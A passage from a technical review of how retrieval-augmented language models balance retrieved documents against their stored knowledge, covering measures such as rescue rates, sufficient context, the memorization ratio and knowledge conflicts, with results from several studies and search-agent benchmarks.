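| Closed-book failures rescued | 74 | 4 |
| Closed-book successes spoiled | 7 | 68 |

GPT-3 did well when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, but when it didn't, GPT-3 lost about half of the answers it had got right without retrieval. The 7-point average combines a large gain in the first case with a substantial loss in the second. The retriever also found the answer for about 63% of the questions that GPT-3 already got right, but for only 31% of those it got wrong.

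Mallen and colleagues addressed this by retrieving documents only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which raised the best score on PopQA by 5.3 points, to 46.5%. These models are four years old, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to current ones, but the reason for splitting the results still does.

The gain on closed-book failures is therefore more informative than the average gain for anyone whose own questions lie outside the model's knowledge. But picking those failures from a single run inflates it. Suppose that a model never answers 60 of 100 invented questions correctly and gets the other 40 right half the time. On one closed-book run, it fails about 80. If the tester simply repeats that run on the 80 failures, the model gets about 10 right, an apparent rescue rate of 12.5% without any documents. This is *regression to the mean*: a group chosen for its bad results tends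 to do better the next time. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the expected size of the effect is

apparent rescue rate = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

with both sums over all the questions. Choosing only questions that the model fails three times in a row cuts the rate in the example to about 4%. A cleaner solution is to choose the questions with one set of runs and then compare new runs with and without documents. How much this matters depends on the settings. When Fasolino ran identical prompts twice with little randomness, the wording changed in 11.6% of 147 pairs, but only one answer changed between right and wrong.

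Rescue rates are also hard to compare between models, because each model fails a different set of questions. A strong model probably fails on more obscure facts, which are harder to retrieve, so it can have a lower rescue rate than a weak model even if it reads the documents better.

### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient for a question if a plausible answer follows from the information in it. This is a better test of whether a document helps than checking whether the answer's words appear in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't refer to the answer key, so a document that states a false answer can be sufficient.

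Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts and then tried to automate the judgment. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of them, while searching for the reference answer in the text agreed on 80.9%. They used Gemini to sort three benchmarks, and the human labels for a fourth set. Accuracy in percent was:

| Questions | GPT-4o, sufficient | GPT-4o, insufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insufficient |
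|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (recent facts) | 89.1 | 44.1 | 73.1 | 33.3 |
| Musique (multi-hop) | 83.4 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 40.4 |
| HotpotQA (mostly multi-hop) | 71.9 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Human-labelled set | 82.5 | 23.1 | 85.7 | 9.6 |

On the three benchmarks, the models correctly answered between a third and three fifths of the questions that the documents didn't settle. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of this. They also found that some were yes-or-no questions, which a model gets right half the time by guessing, and that sometimes the documents supplied one fact while the model remembered the other. Errors by the automatic judge that labelled contexts as sufficient or insufficient can explain only a little. At the error rate in the human-labelled sample, about 1 in 13 "insufficient" contexts would really be sufficient, which would add perhaps 6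 percentage points to the models' accuracy on these questions.

The model still answered some questions correctly without sufficient context after every question it could answer closed-book was removed. Partial clues may explain these answers, but regression to the mean may also explain them if the filter relied on a single run. The much lower figures in the last row come from 52 questions chosen to depend on their context, so the share of correct answers without sufficient context depends as much on the questions as on the model.

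Models also answered more often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Part of its gain from retrieval may therefore come from questions it could already have answered without documents. Testing it with irrelevant documents under the same instructions would help show how much.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) later tested 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient documents.

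Larger models also refuse too often, and in one case the cause was a gap in task understanding. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), GPT-5 had to work out from family facts how two people were related. It called 52.7% of the sufficient contexts insufficient. The puzzles follow conventions that real families don't, for instance about step-parents and in-laws, so GPT-5's caution was often reasonable. When the prompt included the conventions and 16 rules for combining relationships, the figure dropped to 9.8%, and correct answers rose from 44.7% to 89.0%. GPT-5 still recognised 98.5% of the contexts from which evidence was missing, so the rules hadn't just made it call more contexts sufficient. Whether a context is sufficient therefore depends on the task rules as well as the documents. A tester who supplies gold documents but leaves out the rules will mistake the effect of a missing definition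 for poor reading by the model.

The two-way label is also coarse. *CLADE* (2026) objects that it groups passages that narrow down the answer with useless ones. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) considers questions with several parts where the documents cover only some of them. A model should then answer those parts and decline the rest, but a single mark for the whole question can't reward that.

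### Taking a retrieved case apart

Some systems retrieve solved cases instead of encyclopedia pages, and each case has several components that might help. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined one such system, SUMMER, in *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations*. SUMMER uses a language model to predict how a target gene responds when another gene in the cell is suppressed. It first retrieves 11 or 12 related experiments, and the prompt contains descriptions of the genes and the recorded outcome of each experiment.

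Zheng and colleagues deleted one component at a time while retrieving the same experiments in the same order. They scored how well the model told apart different experiments on the same target gene, where 50% is chance:

| Prompt | Does the gene respond? (%) | Does it go up or down? (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and outcomes | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Outcomes only | 58.6 | 68.9 |
| Descriptions only | 53.8 | 50.8 |
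| No retrieved cases | 50.0 | 50.6 |

Removing the descriptions changed the scores by at most 1.33 points. Removing the outcomes lowered them by 4.71 points on the first task and 19.36 on the second, where the model then performed at chance. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might have concluded that the model was reasoning from biological text. SUMMER had already used biological knowledge to choose which experiments to retrieve, so the deletions don't show that this knowledge is useless.

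The model evidently used the link between each retrieved gene and its result, much as larger models learn from correctly paired demonstrations, rather than just copying the majority outcome. When the researchers swapped outcomes between retrieved experiments, which kept the number of genes that went up the same but attached results to the wrong genes, the score on one cell type fell from 67.0% to 62.2%. Swapping the gene names as well restored the correct pairs in a different order and brought the score back to 66.5%. Only about a third of the queries had outcomes that could be swapped, so the effect on those was probably larger.

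When a system retrieves labelled data, comparing it only with a version that has no retrieval can make it look better than it is. Retrieved cases raised SUMMER's macro-F1 for predicting whether a gene responds from 0.46 to 0.79. However, a rule that uses no language model and always predicts each gene's most common result in the training data scored 0.88. A simple rule that uses the same labelled data therefore belongs in the results table.

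### The state of the document store

Retrieval results also depend on what else the retriever could have found. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MatExtractBench*, had 15 models extract values such as the efficiency of a solar cell from scientific papers. In one setup, the program deleted each paper from the store before loading the next. In another, the papers accumulated. The mean F1 was:

| Papers about | Store cleared after each paper | Papers accumulate | Difference |
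|---|---|---|---|
| Nanozymes (nanomaterials that act like enzymes) | 21.64 | 7.42 | 14.22 |
| Perovskite solar cells | 26.85 | 1.76 | 25.09 |

Qwen-Max, the best model on solar cells, fell from 52.45 to 2.43. The retriever may well have returned passages from the wrong papers, but He, Lu and colleagues caution that their scores can't prove this. Confirming it would require a log of the passages retrieved for each question. The setups may also have differed in other ways, including their prompts.

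Clearing the store between papers moves the test closer to the gold condition, because every passage the retriever can return comes from the right paper. This suits a user who uploads one paper and asks about it, while an accumulating store is closer to the situation of a company that searches ten years of reports at once. If the store accumulates, the order of the papers also matters, because the store holds only one paper when the first is tested and all of them when the last is tested. Anyone publishing a score therefore needs to report the contents of the store, the order of processing and any filter on sources.

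How a program splits papers into passages can matter as much. In a small test with five papers per model and task, a splitting method designed for scientific papers raised F1 by 2.5 to 28.0 points over a general one.

### Documents trained into the weights

*Parametric RAG* supplies retrieved documents without putting them in the prompt. Each document in a collection has its own LoRA module, a small add-on to the model's weights, trained on the document's text and on questions and answers about it. For each question, the retriever picks documents as usual, and the system adds their modules to the model. The information in these modules counts as parametric knowledge because it isn't in the prompt, but it comes from the same documents ordinary RAG would use.

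This makes a factorial comparison possible, with the documents in the prompt, in the weights, in both or in neither. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Parametric Injection*, ran it after correcting two problems in the original study of the method. That study had used demonstrations while training some modules, which could teach them the task along with the facts. It had also scored answers by word overlap, which gives "University of Washington" two thirds of the credit when the right answer is "University of Chicago". Tang and colleagues removed the demonstrations and had a language model grade the answers. Average accuracy over the four datasets, each with equal weight, was:

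| Model | Neither | Text | Weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 32.8 | 24.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.0 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 36.0 |

Every model did best with weights and text together. Text alone worked better than weights alone for the two small models, but worse for the largest. In each case, the gain from combining them was 2 to 3 points smaller than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests some overlap between what they provide. With 300 questions per dataset, though, each of these figures could be due to chance.

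The models may have known some of the facts already, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with news articles published after the models' training. Weights alone beat having no documents, so the modules do carry facts, but they did much worse than the text. The modules evidently lose many details. Why, then, do they help a model that has the full text in its prompt? Tang and colleagues argue that they improve its understanding of the document. The modules could also just teach the model how to answer this type of question, and a control with gold passages tests that. It uses a single module trained for question answering in general, in place of the modules for the documents in question (accuracy in %):

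| Model and dataset | Text alone | Text and general module | Text and document modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HotpotQA | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

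Tang and colleagues conclude that the document modules provide more than task skills, and the results for Qwen2.5 7B support this. But for the two smaller models on 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain from the general module alone was nearly as large as the total gain, or larger. The general module also isn't a pure control, because its training passages came from the same datasets and may have taught it some facts.

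Another of their tests also points towards task skills. When they replaced all the retrieved passages with random ones, in both the prompt and the modules, the combination still beat text alone. Neither the prompt nor the modules contained relevant facts any more, so the modules must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model less easily distracted.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tried to separate facts from task skills during training. They first trained one module on the task and froze it. Then they trained a module for each document on top of it, with a penalty for responding to the same directions in the model's internal state:

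penalty = Σ ‖A(task) · A(document)ᵀ‖²

Each matrix A determines which directions a module responds to in one layer, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty is zero when the two modules have no direction in common. A stricter version prevents any overlap. The system then adds the task module once, however many documents it retrieves, whereas ordinary modules add another copy of the task skills with each document.

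As the number of retrieved documents rose from one to ten, ordinary parametric RAG often got worse, while the separated modules usually performed more consistently. The benefit varied between datasets and models, and putting the documents in the prompt as plain text was sometimes competitive. Su and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and don't claim that their document modules contain only facts. Two modules can respond to different directions and still both contain information about how to phrase an answer. Their question-answering scores also rely on word overlap, which Tang and colleagues had found to favour parametric RAG.

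## Documents that contradict what the model knows

When a document agrees with a model's stored knowledge, a correct answer could have come from either. In a *knowledge conflict*, the document contradicts that knowledge. The tester finds a question that the model answers correctly closed-book, changes the answer in a document, and asks again with the altered document in the prompt. Suppose a model correctly answers closed-book that Sidhoum's hunger strike lasted 24 hours, and the tester changes the figure in the document to 72. If the model still answers 24, that suggests it used its parametric knowledge, while an answer of 72 suggests it used the document.

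### The memorization ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this test. Their program picked questions whose answer is a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the passage, usually with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States enters the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They summarised the results with the *memorization ratio*,

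M = o / (o + s)

where o is the number of original answers the model gives and s the number of substituted ones. If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 altered questions, the substituted answer to 60 and something else to the other 20, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%.

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models to answer Natural Questions from one retrieved passage. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). It also rose when a worse retriever supplied the training passages, presumably because the models had learned that the passage often lacks the answer. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5%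 on TriviaQA for a model trained with several passages per question. The ratio therefore depends on how developers train a model to treat documents, as well as on what it knows.

A low ratio can also mean that the model had no competing memory. Longpre and colleagues selected questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, rather than from memory alone, so it may never have known some of the answers. On test questions whose answers didn't appear in the training data, the ratio was only 1.5%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also warns that the ratio can't distinguish between models on questions whose original answers they may not know.

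### Small errors and absurd ones

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how wrong the document was. They wrote more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly or comically, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface. They also included questions that the model got wrong closed-book and gave it the correct document, because a model could pass a test made up only of false documents by ignoring every document. Four of their six models answered as follows (in %):

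| Model | False document: kept own correct answer | False document: adopted its answer | False document: neither | Memorization ratio | Correct document, model wrong before: adopted its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 65 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 35 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 27 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 28 | 79.3 |

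The memorization ratios, calculated here from the second and third columns, are almost the same for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. But Llama 3 gave neither answer about twice as often as GPT-3.5, and the ratio leaves out those cases.

Claude Opus adopted 90% of the correct answers and only 31% of the false ones. This doesn't necessarily mean it could recognise correct answers, because some of the false ones were absurd and the model was probably less confident on the questions it had got wrong.

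The models that Wu, Wu and Zou examined adopted a document's altered answer less often the further it was from the answer they gave without a document. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without a document, GPT-4o said 20 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3 or 300 mg. The correct figure was 30 mg, so GPT-4o was still wrong when it rejected the altered figures. Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they had assigned a high probability to their original answer. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the adoption rate was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject.

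The evidence is stronger for the effect of alteration size than for the effect of confidence, because the researchers set the size of each alteration but only observed the model's confidence. Questions that a model is sure about may differ in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are. Confidence is still useful in practice. Using GPT-4o's closed-book answer whenever it ranked higher in relative confidence raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but errors from ignoring a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

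### Asking for both answers

A model could also report both answers and leave the choice to the user. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023) trained T5 to write two answers to every question, one based on the passage and one based on its own knowledge. The training passages were original, altered, empty or unrelated ones chosen at random. When the passage was empty or random, the model had to mark the question as unanswerable from the passage but still give its own answer.

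The training made the model better at following documents. On questions with altered passages, the 11-billion-parameter version's passage-based answer matched the substituted answer 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% after ordinary training. Its two answers were identical on only 18.5% of those questions.

The supposedly parametric answers are less convincing. An answer that comes only from the weights shouldn't depend on the passage, but accuracy varied a lot:

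| Passage in the prompt | Accuracy of the "parametric" answer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1 |
| Random | 30.2 |
| Altered | 44.7 |
| Original | 74.9 |

The original passage helps because training taught the model to give the same answer twice in that case. An altered passage can also help. With Neil Armstrong's name removed, an article about the first human on the Moon can still help the model recall him. Sometimes the model instead gives the altered answer as its parametric answer, which should come from stored knowledge. After Neeman and colleagues replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak in a passage on psychoanalysis, the model named Remak as the founder in both its contextual and parametric answers. They also found that many correct parametric answers repeated answers from the additional training. With no passage, accuracy fell to 7.4% on questions whose answers didn't appear in that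 training. A model's own label for where an answer came from is therefore unreliable.

### When following the document is right

A high memorization ratio would be bad when a lawyer asks about the notice period in a contract, because the lawyer wants the number in the contract, however unusual it is. It would be good when a patient asks about a drug dose and the retrieved page contains a typo, because the patient wants the safe dose. Misassigned label definitions are more like the contract, because the prompt determines what the labels mean.

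Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, built this difference into their test by using the same conflicts in five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The document's |
| Document only | Answer from the passage alone | The document's |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage | The model's own |
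| Combined | Use the passage and its own knowledge | Both |
| Two documents | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both |

The researchers started with questions that have more than one documented answer. For example, one passage gives fishing as the main occupation in the village of Kodimunai, while another says that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. They asked each model in several ways whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. "Knowledge" here therefore means an answer the model consistently accepts, whether or not it is true. This left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025.

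The passage could agree with the model's answer, contradict it plausibly or contradict it implausibly. The plausible contradictions were real passages supporting the other answer, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones. If a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder from an asteroid, Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative and a dance party is an implausible one.

Conflict did little harm to copying. All five open models scored higher with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Accuracy on the next two tasks, which were multiple choice, was as follows (in %):

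| Model | Document only: agrees | Document only: plausible conflict | Document only: implausible conflict | Memory only: agrees | Memory only: plausible conflict | Memory only: implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
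| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's score on the document-only task was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what the model knows. They call this the largest drop of any model, but Qwen2.5-14B's was 46 points.

In the memory-only results, which are the clearest, every model did much worse when a passage it had been told to ignore contradicted what it knew. Plausible contradictions lowered performance more than implausible ones. This fits ClashEval, where models were more likely to reject answers far from their own.

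The document-only results suggest that memory also interferes with reading the document, but this evidence is weaker. The agreeing and contradicting passages are different texts, not one text with a single word changed, so some may just be harder to read. The pattern also reversed in a follow-up experiment that tested Mistral-7B with weak, neutral and strong versions of the instruction. The model scored 54% to 58% on the document-only task with plausible contradictions and 44% to 46% with agreeing passages. The drop on the memory-only task appeared with all three versions.

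Even with an agreeing passage, Mistral-7B scored only 62.6% on the memory-only task, although its answers in the belief check had shown a consistent belief about every question. The belief check used yes-or-no questions while the test offered four options, and Elhelo and colleagues found that a model may be able to produce a fact in one format but not in another.

Adding a rationale for the contradicting answer raised Qwen2.5-14B's document-only accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% but cut its memory-only accuracy from 25.7% to 4.1%. Because the rationale made the passage longer, Sun and colleagues also tried repeating the original passage to about the same length. This helped about as much as the rationale, or more, on the document-only task and did less harm on the memory-only task, so the rationale's reasoning may not be why models followed the document.

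On the combined task, the five open models gave exactly the two correct answers in at most 2.1% of cases when the contradiction was plausible. On the two-document task, where both answers were in the prompt, the four models with complete results did so in at most 1.3% of cases. These models evidently have trouble giving two answers at all, which is a problem of task understanding, so their low scores on the combined task are not enough to conclude that the document suppressed their memory.

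### Documents that add to memory or miss the point

Most documents don't contradict what a model knows. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces EchoQA, a benchmark built around four relations between a document and a stored fact. If a model knows that the Earth is spherical, a *supportive* document repeats this, a *conflicting* one says the Earth is flat, and an *irrelevant* one says only that the Earth orbits the Sun. A *complementary* document supplies another fact needed to answer the question. For example, if the question is about the shape of the planet where Z-man was born, the document says that Z-man was born on Earth.

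The researchers kept only facts that each model had shown it knew, and even the mildest instruction told the model to combine the document with its own knowledge. Every question also had an "unknown" option. On questions about biology, models chose it at these rates (in %):

| Model | No document | Complementary document | Complementary document, stronger instruction | All needed facts supplied |
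|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 65.8 | 46.1 | 35.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 59.9 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.9 | 62.7 | 23.9 | 0.1 |

GPT-4o and Llama answered "unknown" much more often when given a document containing half of the answer, although they had already shown that they knew the other half. Models sometimes guessed a creature's properties from its name when they had no document, but tended to look for the whole answer in the text when they had one. The stronger instruction stated that the document was insufficient and that the models should use their own knowledge. With it, Llama's rate of "unknown" answers returned to its level without a document, so the model could still access the stored facts but had misjudged which sources it was supposed to use.

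Irrelevant documents had a similar effect. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50.4% of the time with the mild instruction and 0.5% of the time when it first had to write down what it knew. With conflicting documents and the mild instruction, few models other than o1 had a memorization ratio above 10%. Stronger instructions raised the ratio, but it rarely exceeded 60% for scientific and factual questions. The ratio was also higher for popular subjects.

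These results make it hard to say in general whether models rely on documents too much or too little, because the studies gave models different instructions. ClashEval's standard prompt only told models to use the retrieved text, EchoQA's asked them to combine it with their own knowledge, and *Task Matters* sometimes told them to ignore it. A memorization ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the exact instruction.

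### What a conflict can't show about agreement

Cheng, Pan and colleagues left supportive documents out of their main results because the models behaved as expected with them. But it is hardest to tell where an answer came from when the document agrees with the model's stored knowledge. A conflict test doesn't measure how much each source contributes in these cases, because it only shows which one the model follows when they disagree.

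A model can have a memorization ratio of 0% and still use its memory. For example, a model might add up the support for each answer and pick the one with the most, where its memory gives 2 points to the answer it remembers and a document gives 3 points to the answer it contains. When the two conflict, the model always picks the document's answer, so the memorization ratio is 0%. When they agree, the same answer gets 5 points, 2 of them from memory. Either source would be enough alone, so the model would still answer correctly without the document. If a document gave only 1 point to a conflicting answer, the model would pick the answer it remembers.

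A contradiction may also change how a real model treats the whole document. In ClashEval, GPT-4o ignored documents with absurd numbers, which is weak evidence of how it uses ordinary ones.

### Artificial edits and real documents

Altered documents are also unlike most retrieved text. Sun and colleagues cite work by Lovisa Hagström and others showing that findings from synthetic data may not carry over to real use. They also cite a 2024 study by Evgenii Kortukov and others, in which models given real documents corrected their answers more reliably than artificial tests had suggested. However, the models were still more likely to stick to a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the document.

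The edits can be faulty. Longpre and colleagues asked people to mark the answer in a sample of passages. People marked the expected answer in 91% of the original passages but only 82% of those with a substitute answer from the same dataset, so some of the models' "other" answers probably reflect damaged passages. Real systems also tend to retrieve several documents. When Wu, Wu and Zou added four similar documents to the altered one, the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the false answer fell from 58% to 38%. The added documents may have contained the correct answer, as they might in a real search.

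Controlled edits are useful because they isolate the cause of a change in a model's answer. Two real documents that disagree usually also differ in age, source, style and length, and any of these could explain why a model follows one of them. If a tester changes only a name and the model's answer changes with it, the name must have caused the change. The plausible conflicts in *Task Matters* are a compromise, because their passages are real but differ in more than the answer. Running both kinds of test on the same questions would show whether the results from controlled edits hold for natural text.

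### Looking inside the model

An answer shows only which source won. Some researchers therefore look for traces of both sources in a model's internal activity. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied Atlas, a language model trained together with its retriever. They used questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a document, and measured how strongly it leaned towards the altered answer:

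Y = log [ P(altered answer) / P(true answer) ]

The *total effect* of an alteration is Y with the altered document minus Y with the original. To find where this effect arises, the researchers used *causal mediation analysis*. They ran the model on the altered document and saved one internal state, such as a layer's output at one word. They then ran the model on the original document, replacing the normal state with the saved one. The resulting change in Y is the *indirect effect* through that state.

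Nearly all of the effect passed through the states at the words of the answer, such as "Milan" in place of "Stockholm". In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson added noise to other words in the altered document and then restored individual states. The words for the subject ("Sweden") and the relation ("capital") had a similar influence on whether Atlas copied the altered answer. They conclude that the model first determines whether a document is relevant and then copies from it.

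If so, the relevance check is crude. These are some of Atlas's answers to the question "What is the capital of Sweden?":

| Document | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 0.95 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 0.98 |

The last document doesn't mention a capital at all, but Atlas was surer of "Milan" than when the document called Milan the capital.

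The researchers changed internal states and measured the result, so their evidence is causal, at least for how those states influence the choice between two answers. Their account of what each component does is an interpretation, including the claim that some layers translate the copied word for the part of the model that generates the answer. The main experiments used short template sentences, but results were similar with documents from Atlas's own retriever. Farahani and Johansson caution that ordinary language models, which are not trained together with a retriever, may behave differently.

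*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) proposes a simpler measure. It compares how uncertain a model is about its next word with and without the document, using entropy, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it. The *confidence gain* is

CG = H(question only) − H(question and document)

where H is the entropy in bits. Suppose a model gives "Vienna" 90% and "Montreal" 10%, and an altered document moves both to 50%. Entropy rises from 0.47 to 1, so CG is −0.53, and the method treats a negative value as a sign of conflict. In tests on Natural Questions, supportive documents clearly lowered entropy at the words that carry the answer, while contradicting ones tended to raise it, though only weakly in some of the comparisons.

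The formula shows how this correlation can fail. If the document raises "Montreal" to 90% and lowers "Vienna" to 10%, the entropy is the same as before and CG is zero, even though the document has reversed the answer. A contradiction can even produce a positive CG if the model was unsure to begin with.

The paper also uses the measure to steer models. Its method, CK-PLUG, recalculates the probabilities wherever CG is negative, with an adjustable setting that favours either the closed-book prediction or the change that the document caused. On altered Natural Questions passages, adjusting this setting varied Llama 3 8B's memorization ratio between 9.9% and 71.9%, compared with about 43% without intervention. When the method adjusted every word instead of only those with a negative CG, the model gave either of the two expected answers much less often, so the measure helps to find where to intervene.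 But CK-PLUG changes the output probabilities directly, so its success doesn't show how the unmodified model weighed its memory against the document.

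## Search agents and questions about recent facts

A *search agent* is a language model that writes search queries and opens pages, sometimes a hundred times or more, before it answers. It chooses its own documents, whereas in a conflict test the tester chooses them. Parametric knowledge can then affect the score in another way, because what a model remembers influences what it looks for.

Suppose two search agents are asked which Algerian activist staged a 24-hour hunger strike in prison over abuses by the security forces. One searches for those details, reads several reports and finds the name Salaheddine Sidhoum. The other remembers Sidhoum, searches for "Sidhoum hunger strike" and confirms its guess with the first page it opens. Both give the correct answer with a source, but the second agent's method would fail for an activist it had never read about.

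The usual test for such agents is OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find and easy to check. Because the live web changes, researchers also use BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which documents contain evidence for each answer. The collection also includes *hard negatives*, which look relevant but don't help answer the question. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses these tests in three experiments on how much agents depend on memory.

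### Removing the tools

In the first experiment, six models worked without tools and had four attempts at each question in BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH and two broader tests. The share of questions with at least one correct answer, called *pass@4*, ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark and averaged 38.9%.

Pass@4 is a generous measure. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, so its average accuracy per attempt was between 11.1% (if it got each of those questions right only once in four attempts) and 44.5%. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when uncertain. The result measures how many questions a model can produce the right answer to, but not how often an agent would start its search with that answer in mind.

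MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar scores with tools, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but tools added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 points to DeepSeek's, which was 20.4% without them. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *REDSearcher* that the gain from tools is a better sign of search ability than the final score. Of the systems they compared, their own 30-billion-parameter agent scored lowest without tools and improved substantially with them.

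The gain from tools is also an imperfect measure, because a model that scores higher without them has less room to improve. MiniMax gained 51% of a possible 55.5 points, and DeepSeek gained 62% of a possible 79.6. DeepSeek's lead in these percentages is about half its lead in points. Training can also lower the score without tools. Chu and colleagues removed every training question that a model could answer without tools, so their agent had little practice at answering from memory, and its score without tools may understate its stored knowledge. Publishing scores both with and without tools lets readers take these effects into account.

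### Removing the evidence

In the second experiment, the agents could search BrowseComp-Plus as usual, but the researchers had removed every document that supported a correct answer. Average pass@4 was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the models answered closed-book. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5% to 8.0%, but the average for the other five also fell, from 22.5% to 5.8%.

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this drop as a sign of *Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence*, its name for guessing from memory and using search mainly for confirmation. The drop fits that account, since an agent that can't confirm a correct guess may abandon it. But these agents evidently don't give many remembered answers without support, since an agent that simply trusted its memory would have kept most of its 26%.

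Liu and Zhu (2026) report similar evidence in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, including three of the same models. On the 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others didn't, the agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Memory alone therefore produced very few of the correct answers on these questions. It may still have helped agents find the documents, and Liu and Zhu caution that their data can't separate skill at writing queries from the use of prior knowledge in those queries.

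### Other reasons for the drop

The closed-book and blocked conditions differ in their instructions as well as in the search tool. The closed-book prompt asked for an educated guess, while the default search prompt told agents to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that declines to name anyone because it finds no support is following that instruction. Fasolino's small model did the same when its passages were irrelevant. The two Kimi models used a different search prompt and still fell below 3%, so the default wording can't be the whole explanation, although their own prompt may have had a similar effect.

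The hard negatives left in the index could also mislead agents, much as competing statements misled models in Liu's test with hidden codes.

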